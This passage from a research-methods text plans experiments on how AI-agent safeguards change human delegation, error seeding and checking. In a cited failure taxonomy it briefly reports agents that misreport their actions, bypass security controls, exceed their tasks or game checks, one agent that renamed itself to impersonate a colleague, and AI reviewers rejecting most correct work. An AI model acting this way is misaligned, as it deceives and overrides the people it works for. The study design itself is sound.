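The study also doesn't show whether people handle risky tasks differently. For the three tasks that pilot participants considered riskier (two financial transactions and a television repair), He and colleagues provided flawed plans. They provided correct plans for the three less risky tasks, so any difference between the two groups could be due to the plans. The researchers also excluded four people who had produced more than three low-quality plans. Only one of the six original plans was of low quality, so only people who could edit plans could have been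 excluded this way. The exclusion probably made plan editing look slightly better than it was.

The alarm task suggests that participants in the office experiment could introduce mistakes of their own when they review a plan. The software should save both the original and the edited plan. Otherwise, a participant who removes a correct step will appear to have missed an error by the agent.

### Matching the control group

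To isolate protection, the experimenter can give the control group the same information, effort and warnings without the protection itself.

Information is the easiest to equalise. If the 5-second draft display includes the number of recipients in every group, the prompt "Send to 48 customers?" adds no information.

To equalise effort, the control group gets a neutral screen that says "Step finished" and has a "Continue" button. This screen must appear after the email has gone out. Otherwise, participants could use the pause to reread the draft and press stop, which would make the screen a safeguard. The screen should last about as long as people take to answer the prompt. If pilot participants needed 4, 6, 8 and 14 seconds, the software can wait for one of these times, picked at random, before it enables the button on each screen. The average is 8 seconds, so ten screens would cost each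 participant about $0.27 at the earlier rate of $0.20 a minute. Participants have to know about the screens before they choose their tasks, since a delay they don't expect cannot influence the choice.

A third group with no screen is still useful, because in real products the alternative to a prompt is usually no interruption. Suppose people delegate 40% of customer emails with no screen, 36% with the neutral screen and 45% with the approval prompt. Adding the prompt to a product would raise delegation by 5 percentage points, because protection raises it by 9 points and the nuisance of an extra screen lowers it by 4. An experimenter with only the first and last groups would underestimate how strongly people respond to protection.

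An undo button takes no time unless someone uses it, so the control group can have a button of the same size in the same place that does something harmless, such as reopening the task instructions. Both groups can practise with their button for the same length of time.

The instructions should also be the same for every group, except for the sentence describing the safeguard. Every group should read that the agent sometimes makes mistakes and that sending the wrong price list costs $3. "You can restore deleted files with this button" is better than "This button protects you from dangerous actions", which would lead one group to think that the agent is dangerous and that they need not worry. After participants have made their choices, the experimenter can ask everyone how many of the 20 tasks they expect the agent to get wrong. If the undo group expects three errors and the control group five,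 the button has made the agent seem more reliable. The experimenter should report that difference but not adjust the results for it, since the safeguard may increase delegation partly by changing what people expect of the agent.

### Announced safeguards and working safeguards

Medical researchers have long had to separate what a treatment does from how people behave because they think they have it. In a placebo-controlled trial, participants don't know who has the real drug, so both groups behave alike on average. Dunn and Glidden (2015), in *Statistical issues in trials of preexposure prophylaxis*, point out that comparing the groups therefore cannot detect risk compensation, which for drugs that prevent HIV infection is the worry that protected people will take more sexual risks.

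Their best evidence comes from PROUD, a trial in which participants knew whether they were taking the drug. The researchers randomly assigned 275 people to receive it immediately and 269 to receive it after a year. At the end of that year, the two groups did not differ in their total number of anal sex partners, although there was marginal evidence that more people in the immediate group had receptive sex without a condom with ten or more partners. Slightly more people in that group were diagnosed with bacterial sexually transmitted infections (57% against 50%), but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for how often people had been screened. HIV infections were 78% lower among everyone assigned to immediate treatment, so any extra risk-taking was far too small to cancel the protection.

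An open trial like PROUD reveals the combined result of protection and behaviour. To measure them separately, the experimenter can vary both whether participants hear about a safeguard and whether it works. Suppose that the safeguard is a blocker for wrong customer emails, and that the average harm per participant, measured in deductions, is as follows:

| | Blocker works | Blocker does not work |
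|---|---|---|
| **Announced** | $3.50 | $8.00 |
| **Not announced** | $2.50 | $6.00 |

Harm is $6.00 when people have no blocker and hear nothing about one. If the blocker works without their knowing, they behave the same way and harm falls to $2.50, so the protection alone saves $3.50. If they hear about a blocker that does not work, harm rises to $8.00, and the extra $2.00 comes entirely from riskier delegation or less checking. The remaining cell matches a real product, whose users know about a blocker that works. Their harm is $3.50, which is $2.50 lower than with no safeguard but $1.00 higher than if knowing about the blocker had not changed their behavior.

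This is a version of the balanced placebo design, which psychologists have used to study caffeine, nicotine and alcohol. Half the participants receive the drug and half a placebo, and within each half the researchers tell some people the truth about what they received and others the opposite. Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005) explain in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* that researchers must lie outright to two of the four groups.

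When the treatment is a safeguard, the experimenter has to lie only in the cell where she tells participants about a blocker that does not work, and experimental economists would not accept that lie. She can leave a hidden blocker out of the instructions as long as she does not tell participants that they have no protection.

Miller and colleagues suggest "authorised deception", in which the consent form warns that the researchers have deliberately misdescribed parts of the study. Enck, Klosterhalfen and Zipfel (2011), in *Novel study designs to investigate the placebo response*, cite a pain experiment in which such a warning did not spoil the data. They also note that sceptical participants, especially medical students, may doubt what researchers tell them about the drug. This doubt would be a serious problem in a safeguard experiment, because a warning about false descriptions gives participants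 a good reason not to rely on the blocker.

#### Stating a true probability

The experimenter can tell participants the truth in all four cells by announcing a probability of protection. *Accounting for Behavior in Treatment Effects* (Chassang, Snowberg and colleagues, 2015) proposes this for drug trials. Researchers would randomly assign people to a high or low chance of treatment, tell them the chance, and then draw who is treated without revealing the result.

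In the office experiment, one group would read that the blocker has a 90% chance of being on, and the other that it has a 10% chance. If *H* is average harm, Chassang and colleagues' formulas become:

effect of protection = *H*(on, 10%) − *H*(off, 10%)

effect of behaviour = *H*(off, 90%) − *H*(off, 10%)

interaction = [*H*(on, 90%) − *H*(off, 90%)] − [*H*(on, 10%) − *H*(off, 10%)]

The interaction shows whether the blocker prevents more or less harm when people expect it to be on. It might prevent more if they delegate more emails, because there would be more errors to catch.

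Participants must not find out during the session whether the blocker is on. To prevent this, the agent can place finished emails in a locked outbox, where the participant can read but not change them. The outbox sends the emails at the end of the session. If the draw has switched the blocker on, it first removes the wrong emails it detects. The agent should report "Queued" instead of "Sent", because "Queued" is true whether or not the blocker is on.

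The drawback is that some cells become small. Of 200 people who read "10%", only about 20 would have the blocker. With chances of 80% and 20%, the smaller cell would have about 40 people and the standard error of the protection effect would be a quarter lower, but the two groups would have less reason to behave differently. A simulated office can avoid this problem. Nothing participants see before the end depends on the draw, so the software can calculate each person's harm both with the blocker on and with it off, and every participant contributes data to both conditions. The draw is still needed to make the stated probability true and to determine the bonus.

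People seem to respond to stated probabilities. Chassang and colleagues compared six antidepressant trials, some of which gave participants a 50% chance of receiving the drug and others a 65% to 70% chance. Significantly fewer people dropped out when the chance was higher. However, these were separate trials with different participants, so the researchers treat the result as only suggestive.

Reacting to a 90% chance of protection is also different from relying on a safeguard that is certain to be there. If behaviour changed in proportion to the stated chance, moving from no protection to full protection would have 1.25 times the effect of moving from 10% to 90% (1 ÷ 0.8). But some people may treat 90% as certain, while others may worry about the remaining 10%. The main comparison should therefore use ordinary safeguards that work as described, and a second experiment should test the stated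 probabilities.

#### Announcing undo before or after the choice

An undo button is poorly suited to hidden random assignment, because participants see at once whether it restores a file. The experimenter can instead vary when participants learn about the button. One group learns about it before choosing tasks, another after choosing but before the agent starts, and a third never has it.

The first two groups work with the same button but choose under different beliefs, so a difference in their delegation rates is due to the announcement. The second and third groups choose under the same beliefs, so any difference between them in checking or remaining harm comes from having the button while they work. If people delegate 50% of irreversible tasks when they know about undo and 35% in each of the other two groups, the announcement has raised delegation by 15 percentage points. The instructions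 never have to contain a false statement, although the second group may wonder why nobody mentioned the button earlier.

### Carrying out the assignment

Experimenters should normally randomize individual participants, each of whom keeps one safeguard for the whole session. Switching safeguards between tasks would yield more comparisons, but experimenters would then need to balance the order of conditions, and earlier tasks could affect later ones. If participants share a room, screens between desks keep them from noticing that a neighbour has an undo button.

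The alternative is to give everyone in a session the same safeguard, but this has a statistical cost, because people in the same session may resemble each other or hear the same remark from a member of staff. The effective number of participants is:

effective number = *N* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Here *N* is the number of participants, *m* the number per session and ρ the correlation between people in the same session. With 120 participants in sessions of six and a correlation of only 0.05, the data provide about as much information as data from 96 independently assigned people.

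Chance can also distribute experienced users unevenly. If coin tosses divided 40 of them between two groups, one group would receive 25 or more about 15% of the time. To prevent this, the experimenter can sort participants by their experience with agents, then assign them in small blocks that contain each safeguard equally often. With four groups, a block of eight has two places for each safeguard, in random order. Mixing blocks of four and eight makes it harder for staff to guess the next assignment.

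Staff who know the next assignment might unintentionally send a nervous participant to the group with undo. Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *How to maintain the maximal level of blinding in randomisation*, describe a drug trial that avoided a similar problem by randomising coded packages of medicine instead of patients, so that the pharmacist could hand them out without knowing what they contained. Replacing a lost package without revealing its contents was harder. In the laboratory, the codes can be logins that the server links to safeguards in advance, and staff hand out the next login on the list. If a computer crashes, the server should issue a new login with the same safeguard, so that nobody has to look up which one the participant had.

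Participants inevitably know which safeguard they have, but the people who score their work don't have to know. *Considerations of trial design and conduct in behavioral interventions*, a paper on treatments for chronic pain, describes how independent raters can score video recordings or photographs later. Anyone who judges the quality of the finished emails should likewise not see the log, because it would reveal the safeguard.

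After practising with her safeguard, and before choosing tasks, each participant answers a few questions:

1. If the agent deletes the wrong file from the shared folder, how could you get it back?
2. If the agent sends the wrong price list, could you recall it?
3. At what point could you last stop the email?

The control group answers the same questions, because the questions draw attention to irreversible actions and could make people more cautious. Some of the correct answers differ between the groups. Anyone who gives a wrong answer sees the explanation again and retries until they get it right, and the software records the number of attempts. People who needed several attempts should stay in the analysis, for the same reason as those who did not believe in the agent.

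## Planting errors at a controlled rate

Once the participant has chosen her tasks, the agent starts work, and some of that work has to be wrong. If the agent never erred, careful and careless participants would finish with the same files and the same bonus. For each task on the list, the experimenter takes five steps:

1. Write a correct and a faulty version of the agent's work.
2. Define the remedy for the fault.
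3. Test on pilot participants how noticeable the fault is.
4. Draw the schedule of errors before the session.
5. Log what the agent actually delivered.

### Choosing plausible errors

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) provides a ready-made list of things that go wrong with AI agents. The researchers collected 163,487 posts about agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026, from eight Reddit communities and used them to develop 23 categories of failure in seven groups. An AI classifier flagged 6,623 failures in 4,367 of the posts. In a hand-labelled sample, 95% of the failures it flagged were real, but it missed about a third of those present.

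| Group and share of reported failures | Categories | Possible office error |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources (29.0%) | Runs on without progress; wastes time or money; stops too early | Tidies only half the folder |
| Adherence (26.8%) | Ignores an instruction; departs from the agreed plan; plans unwanted work; fails to adapt to changes | Shrinks the one photo it should have left alone |
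| Misrepresentation (17.3%) | Misreports its actions, its surroundings, its tools or its sources | Reports attaching the new price list but attaches last year's |
| Autonomy boundaries (15.7%) | Exceeds the task; acts without asking; bypasses a security control; asks needlessly; leaves its assigned role; gives other agents unauthorised work or powers | Deletes files outside the folder |
| Social norms (6.8%) | Overstates its certainty; agrees against the evidence; flatters or over-apologises; overrates its own work | States a doubtful delivery date as certain |
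| Exposure of information (2.5%) | Discloses confidential information | Copies one customer's address into an email to another |
| Deceptive optimisation (1.9%) | Passes the check but misses the purpose | Marks a complaint as resolved without answering it |

Some of these categories are poorly suited to a delegation experiment. A participant would almost certainly notice an agent that runs on without progress or keeps asking needless questions, and the delay would also make delegation less attractive. Flattery is a poor fit because it does no damage that the participant could repair.

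The list also omits ordinary mistakes, such as misreading a figure on an invoice. Mittal and colleagues were interested in how agents conduct themselves, so they excluded cases in which an agent lacked the ability to do the task. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) help to fill this gap in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, for which they examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent AI systems and looked for the point where each went wrong. The original fault was a wrong decision despite adequate information in 42% of runs, a fabricated fact or result in 26%, and a misread or dropped observation in 11%. An AI model made these classifications, and no human has yet checked a sample of them.

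The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, or around the second step of a ten-step task. In 72% of runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. A realistic seeded error therefore starts early and leaves evidence that a careful person could find, such as last year's date at the top of an attached price list.

An experimenter might also want to plant common failures more often than unusual ones, but there is little evidence of which failures are common. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to describe a failure from memory. Each then read short scenarios for five of the categories and said whether they had experienced such a failure. Across the 23 categories, the share of people who said they had experienced a failure was almost unrelated to how often participants had described it from memory (rank correlation −0.06) or to its share of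 the Reddit reports (0.03). For example, 13 of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology said they had experienced it, but no participant had described it from memory.

The scenario answers are a better guide than posts or recall, but they don't give an error rate. Only 14 to 17 people judged each category, they said whether they had ever met the failure but not how often, and they could not report failures they hadn't noticed. The list is therefore useful for deciding what can go wrong, but not how often. It will also need updating, since adherence failures fell from 31% to 21% of reported failures over the 18 months.

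Participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice, and they rated the more serious failures as harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). These are opinions about written scenarios, and nobody tested whether people would spot the failures. But if the pattern holds in real work, an experimenter who copies real failures will tend to make the costly errors harder to notice. Participants would then seem to neglect costly errors when those errors were just harder to find. Rotating the deductions across tasks prevents this, because the same error costs some participants $3 and others $0.50.

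### Writing the faulty version and its remedy

The correct and faulty versions of a task should take equally long, look equally tidy and end with the same report from the agent. They differ only in the fault. For the four paired tasks, the entries in the error library might look like this:

| Task | Correct version | Faulty version | Remedy if reversible | Remedy if irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
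| Delete duplicate files | Deletes 12 duplicates | Deletes 11 duplicates and a contract with a similar name | Restore the contract from the bin | Report the loss |
| Update the price sheet | Changes 12 prices | Also overwrites the price of a thirteenth product | Copy the price from the earlier version | Report the loss |
| Shrink the product photos | Shrinks all but the cover photo, as instructed | Shrinks the cover photo too | Put back the original | Report the loss |
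| Reset an office tablet | Resets tablet 41 | Resets tablet 14 | Restore tablet 14 from its backup | Report the loss |

Every fault in the table destroys something, because a participant could repair an omission in either version of the task. If the agent left half the duplicates in the folder, she could delete them herself whether or not the folder had a bin.

Participants need a button for reporting a loss, even though reporting it doesn't recover the deduction. Without the button, researchers could not tell from the log whether a participant missed an error or found it too late to repair.

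Each error should also stay within its own task. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies failures from real incidents, includes cases in which an agent carried an unnoticed error into its later actions. Such carryover is realistic, but it would make the error count in an experiment inaccurate. If a wrong price in the sheet also appeared in the customer email, a participant who overlooked it once would lose money twice. Someone who delegated only the email would encounter an error that the experimenter had not planned for that task.

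Experimenters cannot judge how noticeable a planted error is by looking at it, because they already know where it is. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the share of silent defects that participants fixed ranged from 8% on one programming task to 75% on another. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports that people who checked an agent's log of its steps missed small errors with large effects.

Researchers can estimate how noticeable each fault is by having pilot participants examine finished tasks, half of them faulty, with no time limit. If 12 of 20 people find a fault, its estimated noticeability is 60%, although with so few people the true figure could be about 40% to 80%. Faults that nobody finds even under these conditions, or that everybody sees at a glance, cannot distinguish careful participants from careless ones. If several people report a mistake in a correct version, the task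 is ambiguous and needs rewriting.

### Drawing the schedule

The simplest schedule makes an independent draw for each task, as if the computer rolled a die. If each task has a probability *p* of being faulty and a participant delegates *n* tasks, the chance that she meets no error is:

chance of no error = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With independent draws, a participant who delegates all 20 tasks has a 36% chance of meeting no errors at an error rate of 5%, 12% at 10% and 1% at 20%. Independent draws resemble real life, where some people are luckier than others, but they add a good deal of noise. At a rate of 10%, such participants would meet two errors on average, but 12% would meet none and 13% would meet four or more. A participant who appears unusually trusting may therefore have had an agent that made no errors.

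Experimenters can instead fix the number of errors and randomise only their positions. Anthis and colleagues also fixed the number of failures, but put them on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams rather than at random. The office list has five tasks of each of four kinds (reversible or irreversible, with a small or large loss), so a natural choice is to plant an error in one task of each kind. Everyone's list then contains four errors, a rate of 20%, and each task is faulty for a fifth of the participants. Participants should not learn the number, because anyone who had found four errors could safely stop looking.

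A fixed schedule also makes it easy to give every safeguard group the same errors. There are 625 ways to pick one faulty task of each kind (5⁴). The experimenter can draw 50 of these and use each one once in every group, with the same task order each time. With four safeguards, this would take 200 participants, and each participant with an undo button would have a counterpart in every other group who sees the same errors in the same places. The order matters because an early error can change how someone treats later tasks.

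The computer draws the schedules before the first session, but what it plans and what the agent delivers can still differ. If a participant stops the agent before it attaches the old price list, the error never happens, and she has neither caught nor missed it. An automatic blocker or an edited plan can also remove an error. For each scheduled error, the log should record:

- whether it occurred, and if not, what prevented it;
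- when the evidence first appeared on the screen;
- whether the participant repaired or reported it, and when.

The log should also flag any unscheduled mistake, such as a file that failed to open because of a bug.

### How often the agent should err

A competent agent rarely makes errors, so an experiment with a realistic error rate yields little data on how often people catch them. Suppose 50 people in one group delegate 20 tasks each and find 60% of the errors. At an error rate of 1%, the group encounters about 10 errors, and the 60% estimate has a margin of error of roughly 30 percentage points either way. At a rate of 20%, the group encounters 200 errors and the margin falls to about 7 points, or somewhat more because whether a person catches one error is not independent of whether they catch another.

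Frequent errors cause a different problem: participants learn to expect them. Most of the evidence comes from earlier work on tasks unlike office delegation. In one line of research, people look for rare targets, such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag or a letter T among Ls. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening experiment in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

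*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one (a standardised difference of 1.80, which is very large). Their ability to tell targets from other items did not change significantly. Small studies tended to find the biggest shifts in reluctance, so the true average may be lower. The shift was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. The office software should therefore not tell participants after each task whether they missed something. Such feedback would also be unlike most office work.

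People seem to judge how common targets are from the examples they see. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) first reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. When 10% of the images showed such a cell, the students missed 51.1% of them, even though the researchers had told them the proportion. The team then ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. Cancerous cells always appeared in 20% of the images that needed labels, but some workers also received practice images with feedback, 50% of which showed cancerous cells. Those workers missed fewer of the cancerous cells in the images that needed labels.

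Practice tasks in the office experiment could have the same effect. If the agent makes errors on half of them, participants will start the real tasks unusually alert. The agent's error rate during practice should match its rate in the main session and be the same in every group.

Seeded errors can also direct participants' attention to particular places. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a target. Adding 50 displays that all contained a target raised the overall share to 25%, and the students found more of the targets in the original 250. A second experiment used two kinds of target, and the improvement for each kind was larger when more of the added displays showed that kind. In an office, a participant who meets three wrong attachments may start opening every attachment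 and still overlook a wrong deletion. The errors planted for each participant should therefore come from different categories.

People in these studies searched hundreds of displays, each in seconds, whereas an office session has 20 tasks that may each take minutes to check. Participants have less chance to learn the error rate, so the effect could be weaker.

Older research on automation supports the same conclusion. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* summarises studies in which people monitored automated systems less well when the systems were highly reliable. In one study, people detected more failures when reliability was lower, but still fewer than people who performed the task by hand. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites a review by Wickens and Dixon, who found that an aid less than about 70% to 75% reliable may be worse than no aid. The review covered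 aids that give advice, so the figure may not apply to agents that do the work, but it is still a reason to keep the error rate below 25%. Above that rate, participants would be right to avoid the agent whatever safeguard they had.

An error rate of 20% is probably the most that an experimenter can justify. It provides enough errors to compare safeguards, but people may check more carefully than they would with a better agent, so the experiment could underestimate how much a safeguard encourages carelessness. To test this, the experimenter can run a second sample with an error rate of 5%, which needs four times as many participants to produce the same number of errors. If a safeguard such as undo reduces checking by a similar amount at both rates, the result is less likely to be due to an unrealistically bad agent.

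### When people choose how many errors they meet

In Mittal and colleagues' survey, people who had experienced a failure rated their willingness to delegate after it 0.87 points higher on a five-point scale than people who only thought the failure plausible. Experiencing a failure may make it less frightening. But people who delegate a lot also encounter more failures, so they may already have been more willing to delegate before the failure.

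Any experiment that lets participants choose what to delegate has this problem. In the earlier example, people with an undo button delegated 15 of the 20 tasks and people without it delegated 4. At an error rate of 20%, people in the first group would meet an average of three errors each, and people in the second group 0.8. If errors are drawn independently for each task, only 4% of people who delegate 15 tasks would meet no errors, compared with 41% of people who delegate 4.

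Participants in the office experiment choose all their tasks first, so these errors cannot affect what they delegate, but the errors can affect how carefully they check. Suppose everyone checks a task for 60 seconds before encountering an error and for 90 seconds afterwards, and the undo button shortens both times by 10 seconds. The undo group encounters its first error early and does 80% of its checks after it, while the other group does only 30% of its checks after its first error. The average check then takes 74 seconds with undo and 69 without, so the button appears to make people check for longer even though it makes each person check less.

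If participants chose tasks one at a time and saw each result before the next choice, the errors would also affect delegation. People who delegated early would see errors early and might then stop, so the groups could look more alike than they were at the start.

#### Assigning errors to every task

Programming the agent to put an error in every fifth delegated task would make things worse. Someone who delegated only four tasks would never meet an error, and delegating one more harmless task early in the list would move the error to a different task.

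The error schedule should cover all 20 tasks, whether or not the participant delegates them. If resetting the tablet is marked as faulty on a participant's schedule, the agent will reset the wrong tablet if she delegates the task, and the error will not appear if she does it herself. The computer draws the schedule before she chooses what to delegate, and she cannot see it. Cautious and bold participants therefore face the same error rate, an average of one error for every five tasks they delegate.

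Controlling the error rate also helps the experimenter separate caution from luck. Suppose a participant keeps six tasks instead of delegating them, and her schedule had errors planted in two of the six. She avoided two errors, but she could not have known which tasks had them. Another participant with a different schedule might have kept the same six tasks and avoided none. Both made the same choice, so the experimenter can assign them the same expected number of errors avoided, which is 1.2 at an error rate of 20% (6 × 0.20).

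When errors are scheduled in advance, their placement doesn't depend on which tasks people delegate, but the number of errors people encounter still does. The undo group in the example will still encounter almost four times as many. The experiment also doesn't measure how people would have checked the tasks they kept, and someone who delegates nothing contributes no data on checking. The share of errors found is hard to compare between groups too, because the errors in the extra tasks that people delegate with undo may be easier or harder to spot.

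Anthis and colleagues avoided these difficulties by showing everyone the assigned failures before the bidding began and withholding the results of participants' own attempts until the end. Their experiment could therefore measure how errors affect reliance, but not how people check work they chose to delegate.

The office experiment can borrow part of this design. After participants make their 20 choices, the agent first does four extra tasks that the experimenter assigns to everyone, and its work on one of them contains a planted error. Participants have not yet seen an error in the main session, and every group checks the same work, so a difference between groups in how they check these four tasks comes from the safeguard or from chance. The agent then does the tasks that each participant chose.

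People may check assigned tasks differently from tasks they chose to delegate. They may feel less responsible for a task that someone else delegated, or check it more suspiciously because they would have kept it. Participants who kept most of their own tasks also know they have more work ahead and may hurry. Since a safeguard changes how many tasks people keep, some of its apparent effect on checking may come from this hurry. The experimenter should report results for assigned and chosen tasks separately.

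### When a person decides which errors to make

A hidden operator could also use their judgement to introduce mistakes, aiming for a certain error rate. In *Wizard of Errors*, Jansen and Colombo (2022) tested how well people do this. They built a web tool for simulating an object-recognition system and asked ten industrial design students to act as a kitchen countertop that identifies ingredients. All ten had used machine learning in at least one design project.

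Each student watched a video in which someone added 12 ingredients to bowls, one at a time. After each ingredient, the student chose how confident the system should appear and whether it should answer correctly or make one of four kinds of error:

- a segmentation error, in which the system picks out the wrong part of the image, such as a face in the background;
- a similarity error, such as taking sugar for salt;
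- a wild error, such as taking sugar for a carrot;
- no answer at all.

The screen displayed the running accuracy so that students could adjust. They aimed for 50% accuracy in the first round and 70% in the second, with the same video. They averaged 59.1% and 68.7%.

The first figure means the students made about one error too few in 12 answers (0.591 × 12 ≈ 7 correct answers instead of 6). They were hesitant to make errors at the beginning. The second figure is as close to the target as one could expect, since 70% of 12 is not a whole number. The 70% round always came second, so the students may have come closer to the target through practice, or they may find it easier to make fewer mistakes. Individual results had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points in both rounds.

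The average accuracy hides larger problems in the students' choice of errors. They mostly chose similarity errors and hardly ever wild ones, because they looked for mistakes that made sense to a person. One said it would be strange for the system not to recognise something the student could see perfectly well. They also projected their own knowledge onto the machine. They made errors 85% of the time when the ingredient was coconut oil, which some of them did not know well, compared with an average of 31.8% for the other ingredients.

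Students also assigned significantly higher confidence scores to correct answers than to wrong ones, although a real model can be just as confident when it is wrong. Some students expected the system to know when it was making a mistake and tell the user. Jansen and Colombo call their findings preliminary because all ten students came from one faculty and responded to a video rather than a live user. A live session would probably be harder because the operator would have less time to think.

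The preference for logical mistakes could affect anyone who writes an error library. Real agents sometimes fail in ways that few people would invent. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. An experimenter can run a real agent on the office tasks and copy some of its mistakes, including ones that make little sense to people.

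The results suggest that a live operator needs more than a target error rate. An operator told to make mistakes on one task in five would probably start with too few, choose tasks that seemed difficult and pick errors that a colleague might make. To reach the target, an operator who had fallen behind would have to crowd errors into the end of the session. If wrong results also came with more hesitant wording, participants could learn to check only when the agent sounded unsure, and the experiment would measure how well they noticed the operator's hesitation.

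Jansen and Colombo suggest setting the number of each type of error beforehand and letting the software assign them at random, while the operator only identifies the correct answer. In the office experiment, the operator only sorts requests into categories. The software would check the schedule, play the correct or faulty version, and show the same report either way. The operator should not see which version is coming, since someone who knows the next email will have the wrong attachment may answer more slowly or watch the participant more closely. If an operator has to type some replies in full, the experimenter should supply the exact text of each faulty reply and name the task in which to use it.

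## Measuring how people check the agent's work

If a participant leaves a planted error in place, she may never have opened the file, or she may have read it and missed the error. An undo button could make either more likely. The experimenter needs to measure how long participants examine the agent's work, which errors they catch, and how often they object to correct work.

### Starting and stopping the clock

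Review time is the time a participant spends examining the agent's plan, actions or result before accepting it. In the office software, the clock starts when she opens one of these and stops when she accepts it, refuses it, reports a loss or begins a repair. It pauses when she switches to another window. A second clock times repairs, because counting them as review would overstate how long participants who found mistakes spent checking.

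Suppose a participant opens the sent price-list email, reads it and its attachment for 40 seconds, spends 50 seconds on an invoice, returns to the attachment for 25 seconds and then accepts the result. The elapsed time is 115 seconds, but the review time is 65 seconds because it excludes the time spent on the invoice.

Timing a review from when the work becomes available would mostly measure how long the work waited. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. The median time between submission and review rose from 3.9 hours in their earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in their later ones, while the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between their first reviews and their latest. The longer times probably reflect a growing queue rather than closer reading.

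Some safeguards also move work to an earlier stage. In Yan's experiment on permission systems, people who wrote standing rules received 10.9 prompts on average, compared with 18.0 for people who approved every action. But when the time spent writing rules was included, the rule writers took 129 seconds in total and the others took 142, a difference that could be due to chance. The office software should likewise count time spent reviewing the plan, but log it separately from time spent checking results. It should also log time spent watching the agent work separately, because that time depends largely on the agent's speed.

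A window can be open without anyone reading it, but subtracting every period without mouse or keyboard input would remove some of the most careful checking. In *Looks Fine to Me*, an experiment with programmers, participants were not typing for 62% of their time on tasks where they fixed a hidden defect, and 43% on tasks where they missed it. It is better to set a cut-off using pilot sessions in which a researcher can see whether people are reading. If 99% of their reading pauses last less than 45 seconds, the software can count the first 45 seconds of any pause and ignore the rest. The experimenter should also run the analysis without the cut-off to see whether the result depends on it.

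Showing two documents side by side causes a similar problem, because the software cannot detect which one the participant is reading. The simulated office should therefore show one document at a time.

Time limits hide differences between slow reviewers. Under a two-minute limit, someone who needs three minutes and someone who needs four both stop at two. The payment rule already discourages long checks by charging $0.20 a minute, so a limit may be unnecessary. If the session needs one, the analysis should treat any check cut short by the limit as lasting at least two minutes.

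### Why less time is hard to interpret

Spending less time on a result doesn't necessarily mean checking it less carefully. Suppose participants with an undo button spend 40 seconds on each result, and participants without it spend 60. The button may have made people careless. Or, if the undo panel lists the files that the agent changed, they may be checking just as well in less time because the list shows them where to look. People who have learned where mistakes usually occur will also be quicker.

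In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display designed to save time. The 12 participants in their final experiment all worked at a large technology firm and had some experience with agents. Each participant judged eight answers from Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web. They saw four answers with the usual record of the agent's steps and four with the new display, and half of the answers in each set were wrong.

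The new display listed the question's requirements, each marked with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. It also listed the assumptions the agent had made. Participants could click on an entry to see the relevant step and screenshot. The clock stopped when they answered whether the result was correct, before they rated their confidence and explained their answer. In the team's previous study, the recorded time also included thinking aloud and typing, so the times from the two studies are not comparable.

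| | Usual record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Average time when participants found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average time when they accepted a correct answer | 208 seconds | 211 seconds |
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new display increased the number of correct judgements by two out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The gain came from the correct answers, since participants rejected two of these with the usual record and none with the new display. With the new display, participants found errors faster but did not find more of them, and they were more confident when they missed one.

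With only 12 people, the time saving is uncertain and could be zero. The green ticks may explain some of the extra confidence. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand and followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as complete received a tick. Participants could also use a browser, and many redid the task themselves, which may have reduced any difference in accuracy between the displays. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life. A timer that turned red after five minutes probably shortened the longest checks.

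The table also shows why review times for correct and faulty results should be kept separate. The new display saved 41 seconds when participants found an error and no time when they accepted a correct answer. Averaged over all answers, the saving was 12 seconds. A participant can stop checking a faulty result as soon as she finds the fault, but she has to check a correct one to the end. Time spent on correct results is therefore a better measure of how thoroughly she intends to check.

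### Catching errors and stopping good work

Participants can object to a result by stopping the agent, refusing an action, making a repair or reporting a loss. The log provides three rates:

detection rate = faulty results objected to for the right reason ÷ faulty results delivered

correction rate = faulty results fully repaired ÷ repairable faulty results delivered

false-alarm rate = correct results objected to ÷ correct results delivered

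The detection rate counts a stop only when the participant gives the right reason, because people can stop an agent by luck. Some did so when they supervised recordings of OpenAI's browsing agent. The office software can display the question "What is wrong?" with a text box instead of a menu, because a menu of likely faults would show participants what to look for next time.

A participant can also detect an error without fully correcting it. She might notice that the agent deleted a contract along with the duplicates and press undo, which restores the contract but also the duplicates, leaving the task unfinished.

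The detection rate is not enough without the false alarm rate, because a person can catch every error by objecting to everything. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found something close to this when they asked five AI models to review an AI assistant's recommendations. The models rejected over 99% of the faulty recommendations, and in 98% of those cases they named the requirement that the recommendation violated. But as the assistant's account of its steps became more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the most affected model rejected rose from 58% to 96%.

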